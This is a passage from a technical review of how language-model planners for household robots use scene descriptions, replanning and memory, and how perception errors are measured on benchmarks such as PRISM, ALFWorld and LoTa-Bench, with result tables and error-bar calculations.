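| LLM-Planner, fixed plan | 100 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| LLM-Planner, replanning | 100 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

The language model greatly reduced the number of example plans needed, although the perception and movement software had still been trained separately on simulated data. Replanning added only 1.8 points when the system had just the goal and 0.6 when it had detailed instructions. One likely reason is that a better plan cannot fix a failed movement. On a separate validation set, with only the goal given, at least 34% of the plans matched the reference plan, but the robot completed just 13% of the tasks.

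The software adds objects to the object list but never removes them, and the list stores no states or positions. If someone closes a fridge, the list stays the same, and the planner has to infer what happened from the failure of the next step. To reduce false entries, Song and colleagues accepted only detections with at least 80% confidence. This threshold matters more because a false entry stays in the prompt for the rest of the task.

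### Finding out why a step failed

A report that a step failed is enough if the robot only has to try again. But if a kettle is blocking the microwave door, pulling again won't open it, and the planner needs the cause of the failure. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to find it. When a step fails, the planner, GPT-4, writes specific questions about the scene. The VLM answers several times, and a language model summarises the answers for the planner. A language-model check also removes unnecessary steps and replaces the VLM's object names with the ones the robot uses.

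In one simulated task, the robot had to find a green apple:

1. The planner sent the robot to look in a cabinet, and the VLM reported no apple there.
2. The robot tried to open the microwave and failed.
3. The VLM reported that a kettle stood in front of the microwave.
4. The planner added a step to move the kettle.
5. The robot opened the microwave, and the VLM reported the apple inside.

Step 3 adds a relation to the record, "kettle in front of microwave", that the planner had no reason to query earlier. This helps with fields the builder did not foresee, because the software can leave them out of the regular description and look for them only after a failure.

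Skreta and colleagues ran eight simulated tasks ten times each. The full system completed 86% of the runs, compared with 33% without replanning and 38% without the VLM. The drop to 38% overstates the value of diagnosis, because the VLM also supplied facts that the planner needed from the start. In a task that required matching a cube to a crate of the same colour, success fell from 90% to 20% without the VLM but only to 80% without replanning. In the microwave task, which depended more on recovery, the full system completed 80% of runs and the version without replanning completed none.

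A diagnosis can also be wrong. In one run, three of the VLM's five answers correctly identified the kettle as the problem, one identified a cabinet door, and one was inconclusive. The language model summarised them as a problem with the cabinet door, and the robot never moved the kettle. A majority vote in ordinary code would have picked the kettle. In another run, the robot could not place a red cube because a yellow one was in the way. Voting would not have helped there, because the VLM mentioned only that the robot was holding the red cube.

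These tests used early VLMs, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The software should still record a diagnosis as a possible cause and check it after the next step. If the robot moves the kettle and the door still does not open, the software should ask the VLM again instead of repeating the first answer.

### How often to replan and what to keep

Each call to the planner can replace a good plan with a bad one, so calling it after every step is not necessarily safest. Wang and colleagues measured this on the same four pick-and-place tasks they used to compare open-loop and closed-loop planning. One planner replanned only when an action failed. A second also replanned after every two actions, and a third also replanned halfway through the task.

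Replanning every two actions gave the highest rate of fully correct runs in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The effect depended heavily on the model. On the hardest task, making a fruit salad without sour fruit, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 26% of runs when it replanned only after failures, 64% when it replanned once halfway through, and 74% when it replanned every two actions. On the easiest task, putting cubes in a basket in the right order, more frequent replanning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's success rate from 80% to 66% and then to 31%.

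Giving the planner its previous plan when it replanned mattered more. Wang and colleagues normally included this plan, with a note on whether each action had succeeded. Without it, the planner had to start again from the current images and object positions. Including it gave better results in 21 of 24 comparisons, 13 of them statistically significant, and the average gain in those 21 was 28 percentage points. With Gemini replanning every two actions, success on the cube task was 78% with the previous plan and 18% without it.

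Giving the models the previous plan also made them more likely to repeat its errors. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, models corrected a larger share of the mistakes in their earlier reasoning when they did not have the plan. But in 21 of the 24, they also introduced new mistakes more often without it, and these usually outweighed the corrections. A builder could try to get both benefits by supplying the previous plan along with a list, generated by code, of the steps that break the task's rules.

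Wang and colleagues kept the scenes static because a changing scene would favour frequent replanning. Their results therefore do not show how often a robot should replan in a kitchen where other people are cooking. There, the software can observe after every skill, or even during one, and call the planner only when a change affects the plan. If someone closes the fridge after the milk is inside, for example, the software can update the record without calling the planner.

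The planner can work from a single updated record instead of the full history of observations, as in Li, Yan and Mortazavi's system. Keeping the current record, the last plan and the result of each step is a reasonable starting point. The builder may also need to keep some events that the record would overwrite, such as two failed attempts to open the same drawer.

### A lasting record beside live images

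A planner that works directly from images also needs a record, because the current image does not show what happened earlier. *Memory before Goal* (2026) presents humanoid-robot tasks in which a cue appears briefly and the robot must act on it 13.5 to 22.5 seconds after it disappears. For 41% of the steps, the vanished cue is the only evidence for the right action. The proposed system stores past views in which a task object changed, which keeps the memory small without losing short events. The system controls movement directly, but a builder could use the same rule to decide which images to keep for a high-level planner.

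The record can take several forms. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one system that labels video clips by place and time so that a robot can look up where it saw an object, and another that keeps an entry for each object and updates its state when an interaction occurs. These entries are easy to compare with a prediction. Stored clips take more work to search, but they may contain details that nobody thought to write down.

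*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) combined stored images with a library of skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The planner is GPT Astra, a frontier vision-language model. The robot first explores the room with cameras and a laser scanner and saves selected images, called keyframes. Astra uses the collected data to build a 3D simulation of the room, which helps it reason about places outside the current view. During a task, it chooses among skills for walking, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers. Each skill returns its result, so the planner can change its next step after a failure.

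The team demonstrated two tasks in a kitchen that was new to the system. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine that was out of view. The system used the keyframes to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton. Huh and colleagues do not report a success rate or the number of attempts, so the demonstrations show that the combination can work but not how often. The robot is also slow, and the clip of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times normal speed.

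HomeBody's planner sees images, so it is a direct visual planner with a memory. A text planner could use the same design by storing "medicine in drawer_2, seen during exploration" instead of a keyframe. The advantage of a keyframe is that the planner can examine it again for something new, such as the label on the box. But both the keyframe and the text go out of date if someone moves the medicine, and the robot will not find out until it opens the drawer.

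In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 with GPT-6 Astra as its planner walked to a bed, then to a fruit-and-vegetable area, and found its way back to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights. This was again a single demonstration. It tested whether the system could recognise a place under new lighting, and the bed did not move.

The description should include the robot as well as the room. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine frontier VLMs on 1,218 episodes in which a simulated human body had to find an object, walk to it and sit on it. The best model completed 16.8% of the episodes. The models failed mainly because they lost track of where the body was, whether it had arrived and what its last movement had done. They chose movements several times a second, which is harder than choosing skills. Even so, it is safer to write the robot's position and gripper state into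 the prompt than to let the planner estimate them from images, and the robot's software usually has good measurements of both.

### Tracking progress from video

Most of these systems check the scene after a skill ends, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also follow a skill while it runs. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model takes in live video, audio or text. It can talk with the user and call tools the developer has defined, such as a navigation program or a vision-language-action model that moves the arm. In this report's terms, it is a direct visual planner, and the tools are its skills and executors. It can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds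 of decisions.

Hansen and Xu also measured how well the model tracks progress. In one test, it had to assign each video frame to one of five stages, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another, it had to find a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and it scored 91.3% with an average error of 0.96 seconds. The model can also detect success and failure from video instead of still images, which helps it catch spills and slips as they happen.

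A system that plans from text could use a model like this in its perception module. The model would monitor each skill and report events such as "milk_1 slipped from gripper", and the software would update the record without waiting for the skill to end. The model's progress estimate is too unreliable for deciding when to stop, so the software should still check each goal condition separately, including whether the fridge is closed and whether the mug in the user's hand is the clean one.

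## Measuring how perception errors damage plans

A planner can check every goal condition and still fail if the description gets one of them wrong. To measure how much harm description errors do, a builder has to run the same tasks with better and worse descriptions and compare how many the robot completes. Counting the errors is not enough, because a missed mug can make the whole task fail, while a wrong tile colour does no harm.

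### From oracle to real descriptions

The test has four steps:

1. Run the planner on oracle descriptions. Any failures then come from the planner, the executor or fields that the description lacks.
2. Corrupt the oracle descriptions by a known amount, for example by removing 20% of the objects, and run the tasks again. Repeat with larger amounts.
3. Replace the oracle descriptions with the output of the real perception module.
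4. Compare the results task by task.

Measuring the effect of perception errors requires testing the planner with oracle (error-free) descriptions and with real ones, while keeping the starting scenes, prompt, language model and skills the same. If the planner completes 80% of tasks with oracle descriptions and 68% with real ones, perception errors lower its success rate by 12 percentage points. Better perception alone would not fix the 20% of tasks that it fails even with oracle descriptions. A small drop does not show that a weak planner handles perception errors well, because a planner that completes only 20% of tasks with oracle descriptions can drop by at most 20 points.

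The corruptions in step 2 should cover the errors that real perception modules make, including missed objects, invented objects, and wrong names or states. *HEAL* (2025) describes tests that add irrelevant objects to the planner's scene list, remove objects the task needs, or replace names with synonyms. An irrelevant object or a synonym should leave the planner's goal unchanged. If a needed object is missing, the planner should not continue as if it were there. For example, if the clean mug disappears from the kitchen description, the planner should search for it or ask the user instead of handing over the dirty mug. *GraphPilot* (2025) gives an example of suitable amounts of corruption. It tested driving software with 20 to 60% of the objects and relations removed from the scene graph, or 10 to 30% of the labels changed.

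Comparing results task by task also makes the test more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models in general. Of *n* tasks, suppose the robot completes *b* only with the oracle description and *c* only with the real one. The difference in success rate and its standard error are then

*difference = (b − c) / n*

*standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n*

With 200 tasks, *b* = 30 and *c* = 6, the difference is 12 points and the standard error is 2.9 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 4.3 points. If the corruption is random, the builder should run each task several times with different errors and average the results for each task before calculating the difference and standard error, because repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks.

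### How missed objects add up

Suppose a task needs four objects and the detector finds each one with probability 0.8. If the misses are independent, one look finds all four with probability

*0.8⁴ = 0.41*

Two independent looks both miss a given object with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so together they find all four with probability

*(1 − 0.04)⁴ = 0.85*

If the detector misses the same objects every time, the second look adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.41.

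Real detectors fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the probability that the detector misses an object again after missing it once. The probability of having found all four objects after *k* looks is then

*(1 − 0.2 · r^(k−1))⁴*

| Looks | Independent misses (*r* = 0.2) | Long-lasting misses (*r* = 0.8) | Permanent misses (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 85% | 50% | 41% |
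| 5 | Over 99% | 71% | 41% |

The detector finds 80% of objects per look in all three columns, so a builder cannot predict from that rate alone how much a second look will help. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) reports that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, which makes the first column unrealistic for a robot that keeps taking images from the same place.

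Misses can also be linked across objects. If one blurred image hides all four objects at once, a single look could find the full set up to 80% of the time. If the detector never misses two objects in the same image, the figure could be as low as 20%. These figures give the chance of a complete object list, not the planner's success rate, because a planner may find a missing object by opening a cupboard or fail even with a complete list.

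A test can reproduce lasting errors by giving each object two states, "detected" and "missed", with a set chance of switching between them. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) did this in a driving simulator in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They separately varied how often the perception system missed a vehicle and how long each miss lasted, up to an average of ten seconds. They argue that losing an object for a long time may matter more than the average error. This is plausible for a household robot too, because a mug that disappears for one image may not affect the plan, while one that stays missing can make the planner give up.

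How long errors last also affects which kind of memory works best. Li and colleagues randomly added or removed items in the simulator's text observations on cooking tasks. With errors every five steps, success fell from 74% to 62% for ReAct and from 71% to 62% for another planner that also relies on a long history. Their planner, which keeps updating a single scene graph, stayed at 93%. Each error affected only one observation, so later updates could correct the graph, while the other planners kept the false text in their prompts.

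This advantage would probably shrink if the errors lasted. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examined graphs that a VLM built from images of simulated houses. The VLM often labelled a dining table as a side table or just a table, and six types of furniture accounted for 61% of its false detections. Requiring several sightings before accepting an object did not remove these errors. If the VLM makes the same mistake in every image, updating the graph will not correct it.

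### PRISM: perfect lists, missing objects and a VLM

Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied most of this procedure to language-model planners. Their benchmark, released that May, has 300 tasks in five simulated apartments with four to eight rooms each. The 120 basic tasks name the objects and actions directly. The 90 reasoning tasks only imply the goal. For example, "I'm tired" means the robot should find a bed. The 90 long tasks involve three to five objects. The robot has 60 steps for each task.

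At every step, the language model receives a list of visible objects with their identifiers and states. It also has an inventory of each room's contents, a summary of its progress and a prediction of which room to visit next. It then chooses one of 21 actions. Some of these, such as turning by a given angle, are more detailed than the skills considered here. In the main test, the object lists came from the simulator and were always correct. The table gives success rates in percent.

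| Model | Basic | Reasoning | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.5 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 79.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 66.7 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 53.7 |

Even with perfect object lists, GPT-5.2 failed 17.7% of the tasks. Perception errors cannot explain the wide gap between models on the long tasks, since every model received correct lists. Lim and colleagues report that the weakest model often completed the early parts of a long task and then lost track of the rest. Current models would probably score higher.

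Lim and colleagues then changed the perception and memory inputs for GPT-5.2 on a smaller set of tasks. They report 45 tasks, but their percentages suggest 50, so the table also gives each percentage as a number of tasks out of 50. Token counts are in thousands per task.

| Change | Success (%) | Tasks out of 50 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 37 | 113 |
| 20% of visible objects dropped | 72 | 36 | 108 |
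| 40% of visible objects dropped | 64 | 32 | 127 |
| VLM names the visible objects | 62 | 31 | 212 |
| 20% of memory dropped | 72 | 36 | 118 |
| 40% of memory dropped | 68 | 34 | 118 |
| Progress summary removed | 38 | 19 | 154 |
| Summary replaced by the list of past actions | 62 | 31 | 131 |
| Prediction of the next room removed | 66 | 33 | 116 |
| Text inventory of the rooms removed | 60 | 30 | 120 |
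| Picture of the floor plan added | 72 | 36 | 154 |

Removing the progress summary did far more damage than dropping 40% of the visible objects. Without it, the planner kept repeating things it had already done. The list of past actions contains much of the same information, but it made up for only part of the loss. Removing the room inventory lowered performance by 14 points, mostly on the reasoning tasks. To respond to "I'm hungry", a planner needs a record of which room has a dining table, because the current image may not show the table.

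The planner also had help recovering from dropped objects, because an object could reappear when the robot moved closer and the room inventory stayed correct even as visible objects dropped out. A robot that built its own inventory from the same faulty detections would probably lose more than these 2 and 10 points.

### What 50 tasks can show

The size of the smaller set matters because many of the differences are only a few percentage points. With 45 tasks and one run of each, a 74% success rate would mean 33.3 completed tasks. The only percentage in the table that gives a whole number of tasks out of 45 is 60%, whereas all of them give whole numbers out of 50, where each task is worth two percentage points.

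The two-point drop with the floor plan was therefore a difference of one task. Leaving out 20% of the visible objects also changed the result by one task. Lim and colleagues suggest that the floor plan sometimes led the planner to the nearest room instead of the right one, but a difference this small does not need an explanation. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 37 successes out of 50 runs from about 60% to 84%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars can be very misleading with such small samples.

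Comparing the same tasks helps, but Lim and colleagues do not report which tasks changed. The best case for a real effect is that every changed task went from success to failure. If perception errors had no effect, each changed task would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of *m* changes all in the same direction would be

*2 × (½)^m*

For the 40% drop, *m* is 5 and the probability is 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. For the VLM, *m* is 6 and the probability is 0.03, but it would rise to 0.07 if the same 12-point loss came from seven tasks going from success to failure and one going the other way. The 36-point loss from removing the progress summary is statistically significant whichever tasks changed.

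Lim and colleagues conclude that the VLM did more damage than random drops because it tended to miss objects that mattered for the task, such as a fridge. This fits the calculation for permanent misses, but 62% and 64% differ by only one task. Token use is better evidence that the two conditions differ, since it nearly doubled with the VLM but rose by only 12% with the 40% drop. Lim and colleagues attribute the increase to longer reasoning as the planner tried to recover.

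The VLM condition also used information from the simulator. The VLM named only the types of object it saw, and the software supplied the true identifiers of every visible object of those types. If the VLM wrote "mug" in the example kitchen, the planner would receive both mug_1 and mug_2, even if the VLM had noticed only one. The software would presumably discard an invented object, because it would have no true identifier to match. A complete perception module has to tell the mugs apart and avoid inventing objects without this help, so 62% is probably too high an estimate for a real system.

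### The same swap on a larger scale

An older test, *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), had a robot and a simulated person share household tasks, with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, directing each of them. The planners read a text graph of the rooms, furniture and objects. The pair completed 57% of tasks when the simulator supplied the facts the planners had observed so far, but 30% when a system called ConceptGraphs built the graph from colour and depth images. The test used enough tasks to keep the error bars on these rates to one to two points.

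The average share of required conditions the planners met fell less, from 76% to 56%, so many failed tasks were partly complete. The tasks also took nearly twice as many simulation steps. Typical errors included labelling shelves as tables and assigning a table to the wrong room, and the planners struggled to correct them. Random drops do not reproduce these errors. A missing table may prompt the robot to search for it, while a table assigned to the wrong room sends the robot to a room that doesn't have one.

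Both conditions used trained skills that sometimes failed. With perfect skills and a correct graph, the pair completed 73% of tasks, so imperfect skills lowered the completion rate by 16 points and imperfect perception lowered it by a further 27. The main comparison did not test perfect skills with real perception, so some of the 27 points may come from perception and skill errors making each other worse, for example when the robot fails to pick up an object and the graph then records the wrong location for it.

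### StopWatch: correcting one field at a time

Replacing the whole description measures the total loss but not which fields cause it. In *Stopwatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of two fields by correcting the text in stages. Their robot has to find a named object in an unfamiliar simulated building and stop beside it. One model looks at the camera images and writes which objects are in view, whether the target is among them and roughly how far away it is. A second model reads this text together with the images and chooses to move forward, turn or stop. Although this model sees images and chooses smaller steps than "open the fridge", the method would work for a text-only planner.

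Liu and colleagues trained a version that used images without any text. It came within 25 cm of a suitable viewpoint of the target in 76% of runs but succeeded in only 52%, often because it walked past the target. The same kind of model succeeded in 89% of runs when it received correct text at every step. This suggested that the main problem was recognising the target and judging its distance, not searching the building.

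They then tested the final system on 2,309 runs with types of target that had not been targets during training:

| Text given to the second model | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Predicted objects and distance | 69.6 |
| Predicted objects, true distance if the target was correctly reported | 78.6 |
| True objects and distance | 91.6 |

True text raised success by 22.0 points in total. With this many runs, the margin of error on each rate is at most about two points. The first correction changed the distance only when both the predicted and true object lists contained the target, so its 9.0-point gain measures the effect of misjudging the distance to a target the first model had recognised. The second correction added 13.0 points by restoring missed objects and removing invented ones. It also supplied the distance to any target the first model had missed, so part of this gain depends on correcting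 both the object list and the distance. Correcting the object list first might have divided the 22 points differently.

The program that produced the training examples succeeded in 96.1% of the same runs, so the second model had little room to improve once its text was correct. However, it was trained only on correct text and may have relied too heavily on the text it was given. Training it on text with realistic errors might recover some of the 22 points without improving perception.

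The gain from true information also depends on the task and on what information the planner already has. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the true states of visible objects added only 2.1 to 3.6 points for VLMs that planned from images.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the full system's 703 failures by cause. The first model reported a target that was not in view in 34% of them, underestimated the distance to a visible target in 26% and missed a visible target in 9%. A test that only dropped objects would not have measured the most common cause. False detections were especially harmful here because stopping in the wrong place ends the run. In the example kitchen, a false report of a clean mug might only make the robot waste a trip, provided it checks the mug before handing it over.

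The "true" text itself needed checking. The original benchmark counted a stop beside a couch as a failure if the label in the data was "sofa". Some objects had wrong labels or none. Liu and colleagues merged equivalent names and removed about a quarter of the runs because of labelling errors. Under the original scoring, true text raised success only from 53.9% to 72.6%, which would have made the second model appear to have much more room to improve. A builder should read some of the oracle run's failures before blaming the planner.

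### Choosing a perception module by its effect on the task

The usual accuracy scores can point to the wrong perception module. Recall is the share of real objects that a module reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. Liu and colleagues tested several models in the perception role, with true distances supplied whenever a model correctly reported the target:

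| Perception model | Recall for the target (%) | F1 for all objects (%) | Success (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7 | 57.8 | 72.9 | 6.4 |
| Their own trained model | 77.9 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 58.6 | 81.4 | 9.3 to 16.6 |

The paper's own model had the highest F1 score and the lowest recall for the target, and it came second of four in success. It beat two models with higher recall because it invented fewer objects. Neither F1 nor target recall ranked the four models in order of success. GPT-6 Astra did best, mainly because it recognised small targets, but it was at least nine times slower per step than the paper's own model.

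Pandey and colleagues found a similar problem when they used scene graphs to answer questions about a house. They added a filter that removed or renamed types of object the VLM often got wrong, which raised the graph's F1 score from 48.8% to 56.3%. But the filter also removed objects needed to answer questions about which of two objects appeared first. A simple program using the graph had answered 46.6% of those questions correctly, and with the filter it answered only 32.9%. A less strict filter raised its accuracy to 42.5%. For the kitchen robot, a filter that deletes every doubtful mug might also improve the F1 score but leave the planner with no mug to bring.

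## What each benchmark tells the planner

Each benchmark determines what information the planner receives, as well as the tasks and the scoring. Some benchmarks supply a correct list of every object in the room, while others supply only camera images or nothing about the room. A planner that completes 90% of household tasks on one benchmark may therefore be worse than a planner that completes 60% on another.

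The table shows the usual inputs of four benchmarks, two of which have two versions. Three of the four build on ALFRED, the household benchmark that the R2C and LLM-Planner systems ran on.

| Benchmark | Object list | Identifiers | States | Failure reports | Symbolic goal | Images | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, text | All furniture, then the objects at each place visited | Yes | Open or closed | "Nothing happens" | No | No | Text game |
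| ALFWorld, images | Furniture names, from the list of allowed actions | Yes | No | Worked or failed | No | Yes | Simulator |
| LoTa-Bench, ALFRED | None for this room | No | No | None | No | No | Simulator, which locates objects itself |
| LoTa-Bench, VirtualHome | Kinds of object in the home, from the list of skills | No | No | None | No | No | Simulator, which locates objects itself |
| Embodied Agent Interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, with relations | None | Yes, in three of four tests | No | Symbolic simulator, where valid actions always work |
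| EmbodiedBench, household tasks | Names in the list of allowed actions | Yes | No | Reason for failure | No | Yes | Simulator |

The executor can affect a task's difficulty as much as the description does. In LoTa-Bench, when the planner outputs "find a mug", the executor takes the robot straight to a mug, wherever it is, while in ALFWorld the planner has to decide which cupboards to search.

### The same tasks in text and images

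*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs the ALFRED simulator with a text game generated from a PDDL description of each simulated room. There are six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. At the start, the planner reads the names of all the furniture it can visit. When it reaches a table or opens a cupboard, the game lists the objects there, for example "mug 1" and "tomato 2". The score is the success rate on 140 tasks in rooms used for training and 134 in new rooms.

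In the original experiment, Shridhar and colleagues tested whether skills learned in the text game carry over to images. They trained a small language network, BUTLER, to imitate an expert program in the game, then moved it to the simulator without further training. There, an object detector filled in the same sentence templates from camera images, and a path planner with a map of the furniture handled navigation. The table gives success rates in percent.

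| Setting | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40 | 35 |
| Simulator with true object labels and perfect movement | 37 | 26 |
| Simulator with detector and path planner | 19 | 10 |
| The same, with goals written by people | 8 | 3 |

In new rooms, the score was 25 points lower in the full simulator than in the text game. Nine of those points were lost even with true labels and perfect movement, so that loss came largely from differences between the two worlds. For instance, the game allows a large pot to go into a microwave, but the simulator does not. Detection and movement together accounted for the other 16 points, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

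Training in text did have an advantage. In a separate comparison with true labels and perfect movement, a network trained only in the text game completed 34.3% of tasks in new rooms, against 23.1% for one trained only in the simulator. Training in the game was also about seven times faster. In familiar rooms, the simulator-trained network did better, completing 33.6% of tasks against 27.1%.

GPT-4o with Byrd and colleagues' rule checker and solver has since completed 98.5% of the text tasks, so the text version now barely distinguishes between good planners. With 134 tasks, a planner that scores 97% completes only four more than one that scores 94%.

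### One planner on both versions

*RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) tests the same trained model on both versions of ALFWorld. The model, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, plays six roles. As scheduler, it decides what to do next and calls on itself in the other five: suggesting where to look, checking whether the target is in view, describing the target, writing the actions, and summarising what happened.

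RoboAgent is closer to a text planner than its image input suggests. The scheduler works from a written history, and the role that writes the actions reads a written description of the target. Only the roles that check, describe and summarise receive images. Running RoboAgent on the text game therefore resembles replacing a real perception module with an oracle description.

To adapt the system, Xu and colleagues made four changes and did no further training:

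- The list of places to search comes from the game's opening text, which names all the furniture.
- To check whether the target is in view, software looks for its name in the latest object list.
- The description of the target is a fixed sentence plus any properties the game has reported.
- The summary of past actions no longer uses an image.

With images, RoboAgent completed 77.6% of the tasks. With text, it completed 92.1% in familiar rooms and 94.0% in new ones. The image score is almost certainly for the new rooms, because 77.6% is 104 of the 134 tasks there and doesn't match any whole number of the 140 tasks in familiar rooms. If so, text raised the number of completed tasks in new rooms from 104 to 126.

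Xu and colleagues conclude that planning is easier in the text version and that visual recognition remains a key limit. Their analysis of failures supports the first point more fully than the second. They attribute 13 of the 30 failures with images (about 43%) to object recognition, 6 (20%) to running out of steps while searching, 6 (20%) to low-level control and 5 (17%) to ignored preconditions.

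If the text had fixed all 13 recognition failures and changed nothing else, the score would have been 117 of 134, or 87.3%. At least nine more tasks must have succeeded for other reasons. Some of the control failures came from simulator faults that the text game may not have. In some tasks, the target was not visible from any position the robot could reach, whereas the game lists everything at a location. The text version therefore removes some obstacles unrelated to recognition, so its 94.0% score does not predict how RoboAgent would do with a perfect camera-based detector.

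The size of the gap also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues quote GPT-4o scores of 83.6% with text in new rooms and 24.0% with images, but these come from earlier papers whose setups may differ. Some earlier tests with images also gave the planner a written report after each action, which could list newly visible objects. A planner with a "visual" score may therefore have had a partial object list as well as images, while RoboAgent was told only whether each action was available.

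### Planning without a description of the room

The baseline planner in *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) receives a prompt containing an instruction, some worked examples and the steps so far. It receives no image, no description of the room and no report on whether the last step worked. The language model picks the most probable skill from a fixed list, much like SayCan but without the term for each skill's chance of success.

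GPT-3 had a success rate of 21.4% on ALFRED tasks, and GPT-4 reached 40.4% in a modified setup. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters rose from 13.7% to 60.1% after training on ALFRED's own examples. These scores date from 2024 or earlier, but they still show how much of a household benchmark a planner can complete without any information about the room.

This was possible because the executor had the location of every object and used the nearest one when there were several of the same kind. Choi and colleagues also left out tasks that involve two objects of the same kind, since the planner could not tell them apart. In ALFWorld, where the planner has to search, Shridhar and colleagues' network completed no tasks when it received neither text nor images.

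The baseline also did about equally well in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, with one LLaMA 2 model completing 17.8% and 17.7% of tasks respectively. This is not evidence that it generalises well, because the baseline gets no information about the room, so an unfamiliar one can't affect its planning.

The VirtualHome half of LoTa-Bench uses a different score, the average share of required conditions that the robot meets. GPT-3 scored 40.8% and GPT-4 34.2%. In 2026, Xu and colleagues reported 22.1% for RoboAgent, but their planner also received feedback on whether each action had succeeded. The VirtualHome skill list contains only objects from the current home, so it also serves as a list of the objects there, whereas the ALFRED list covers objects from all the training scenes.

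Choi and colleagues also tested failure reports on 208 ALFRED tasks. A typical message was that an object was not visible because it was in a particular container. This is effectively a scene description, since it gives the planner the object's location. With these messages and some examples of replanning, the larger of two LLaMA 2 models completed 50 tasks instead of 45, while the smaller completed 37 instead of 44. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

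### Four scores from symbolic states

The Embodied Agent Interface goes to the other extreme. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, give the language model a correct symbolic description of the objects, their states and their relations, and test four abilities separately:

- Goal interpretation: turn an instruction into a formal goal. The score is F1 over the goal's conditions.
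- Subgoal decomposition: write a series of intermediate states that lead to a given formal goal. Software searches for actions that connect them.
- Action sequencing: write the actions for a given formal goal. A simulator checks whether they run and reach it.
- Transition modelling: write the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL. The score combines F1 with the share of tasks that a solver can plan using these rules.

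The tasks come from VirtualHome and from BEHAVIOR, a simulated benchmark whose longer plans average 14.6 steps. Testing each ability separately helps locate faults. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of BEHAVIOR action sequences, for instance by reaching into a closed container without opening it first. For the task "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate.

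*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition that used a hidden test set with new tasks. Each cell below gives the BEHAVIOR score, then the VirtualHome score, in percent. The first row is from the original 2024 test, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| System | Goal interpretation | Subgoals | Action sequencing | Average of all four abilities |
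|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | 81.6 / 42.7 | 60.0 / 89.4 | 81.0 / 65.2 | 74.9 / 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training for the test | 85.4 / 37.8 | 59.0 / 71.3 | 72.0 / 67.6 | 73.4 / 61.2 |
| AxisTilted2, the winning team | 99.6 / 65.4 | 97.0 / 78.7 | 98.0 / 82.6 | 98.5 / 81.7 |

The average mixes F1 scores with success rates, so it is not a share of completed tasks. The action-sequencing score excludes mistakes in understanding the instruction because the model receives the correct goal. On VirtualHome, even the winner interpreted goals much less accurately than it planned for them. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) addresses goal interpretation by training a model to choose among several candidate goals, because an error at this stage affects every later step.

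Published scores from 2026 vary widely. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models completed 32.6% and 35.7% of VirtualHome action sequences. *ReCAPA* (2026) reports 77.0% for action sequencing and 53.0% for subgoals on BEHAVIOR and presents these as leading scores, ahead of o1-preview. But Li and colleagues had measured higher scores for o1-preview, 81.0% and 60.0%, so a claim to beat an older model is worth checking against that model's original score.

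Bao and colleagues list two limits that matter for robots: the planner reads an error-free state, and every valid action succeeds. The benchmark can therefore show that a language model understands what a closed fridge implies, but not what happens when the door jams or the description is wrong.

### Changing the information on purpose

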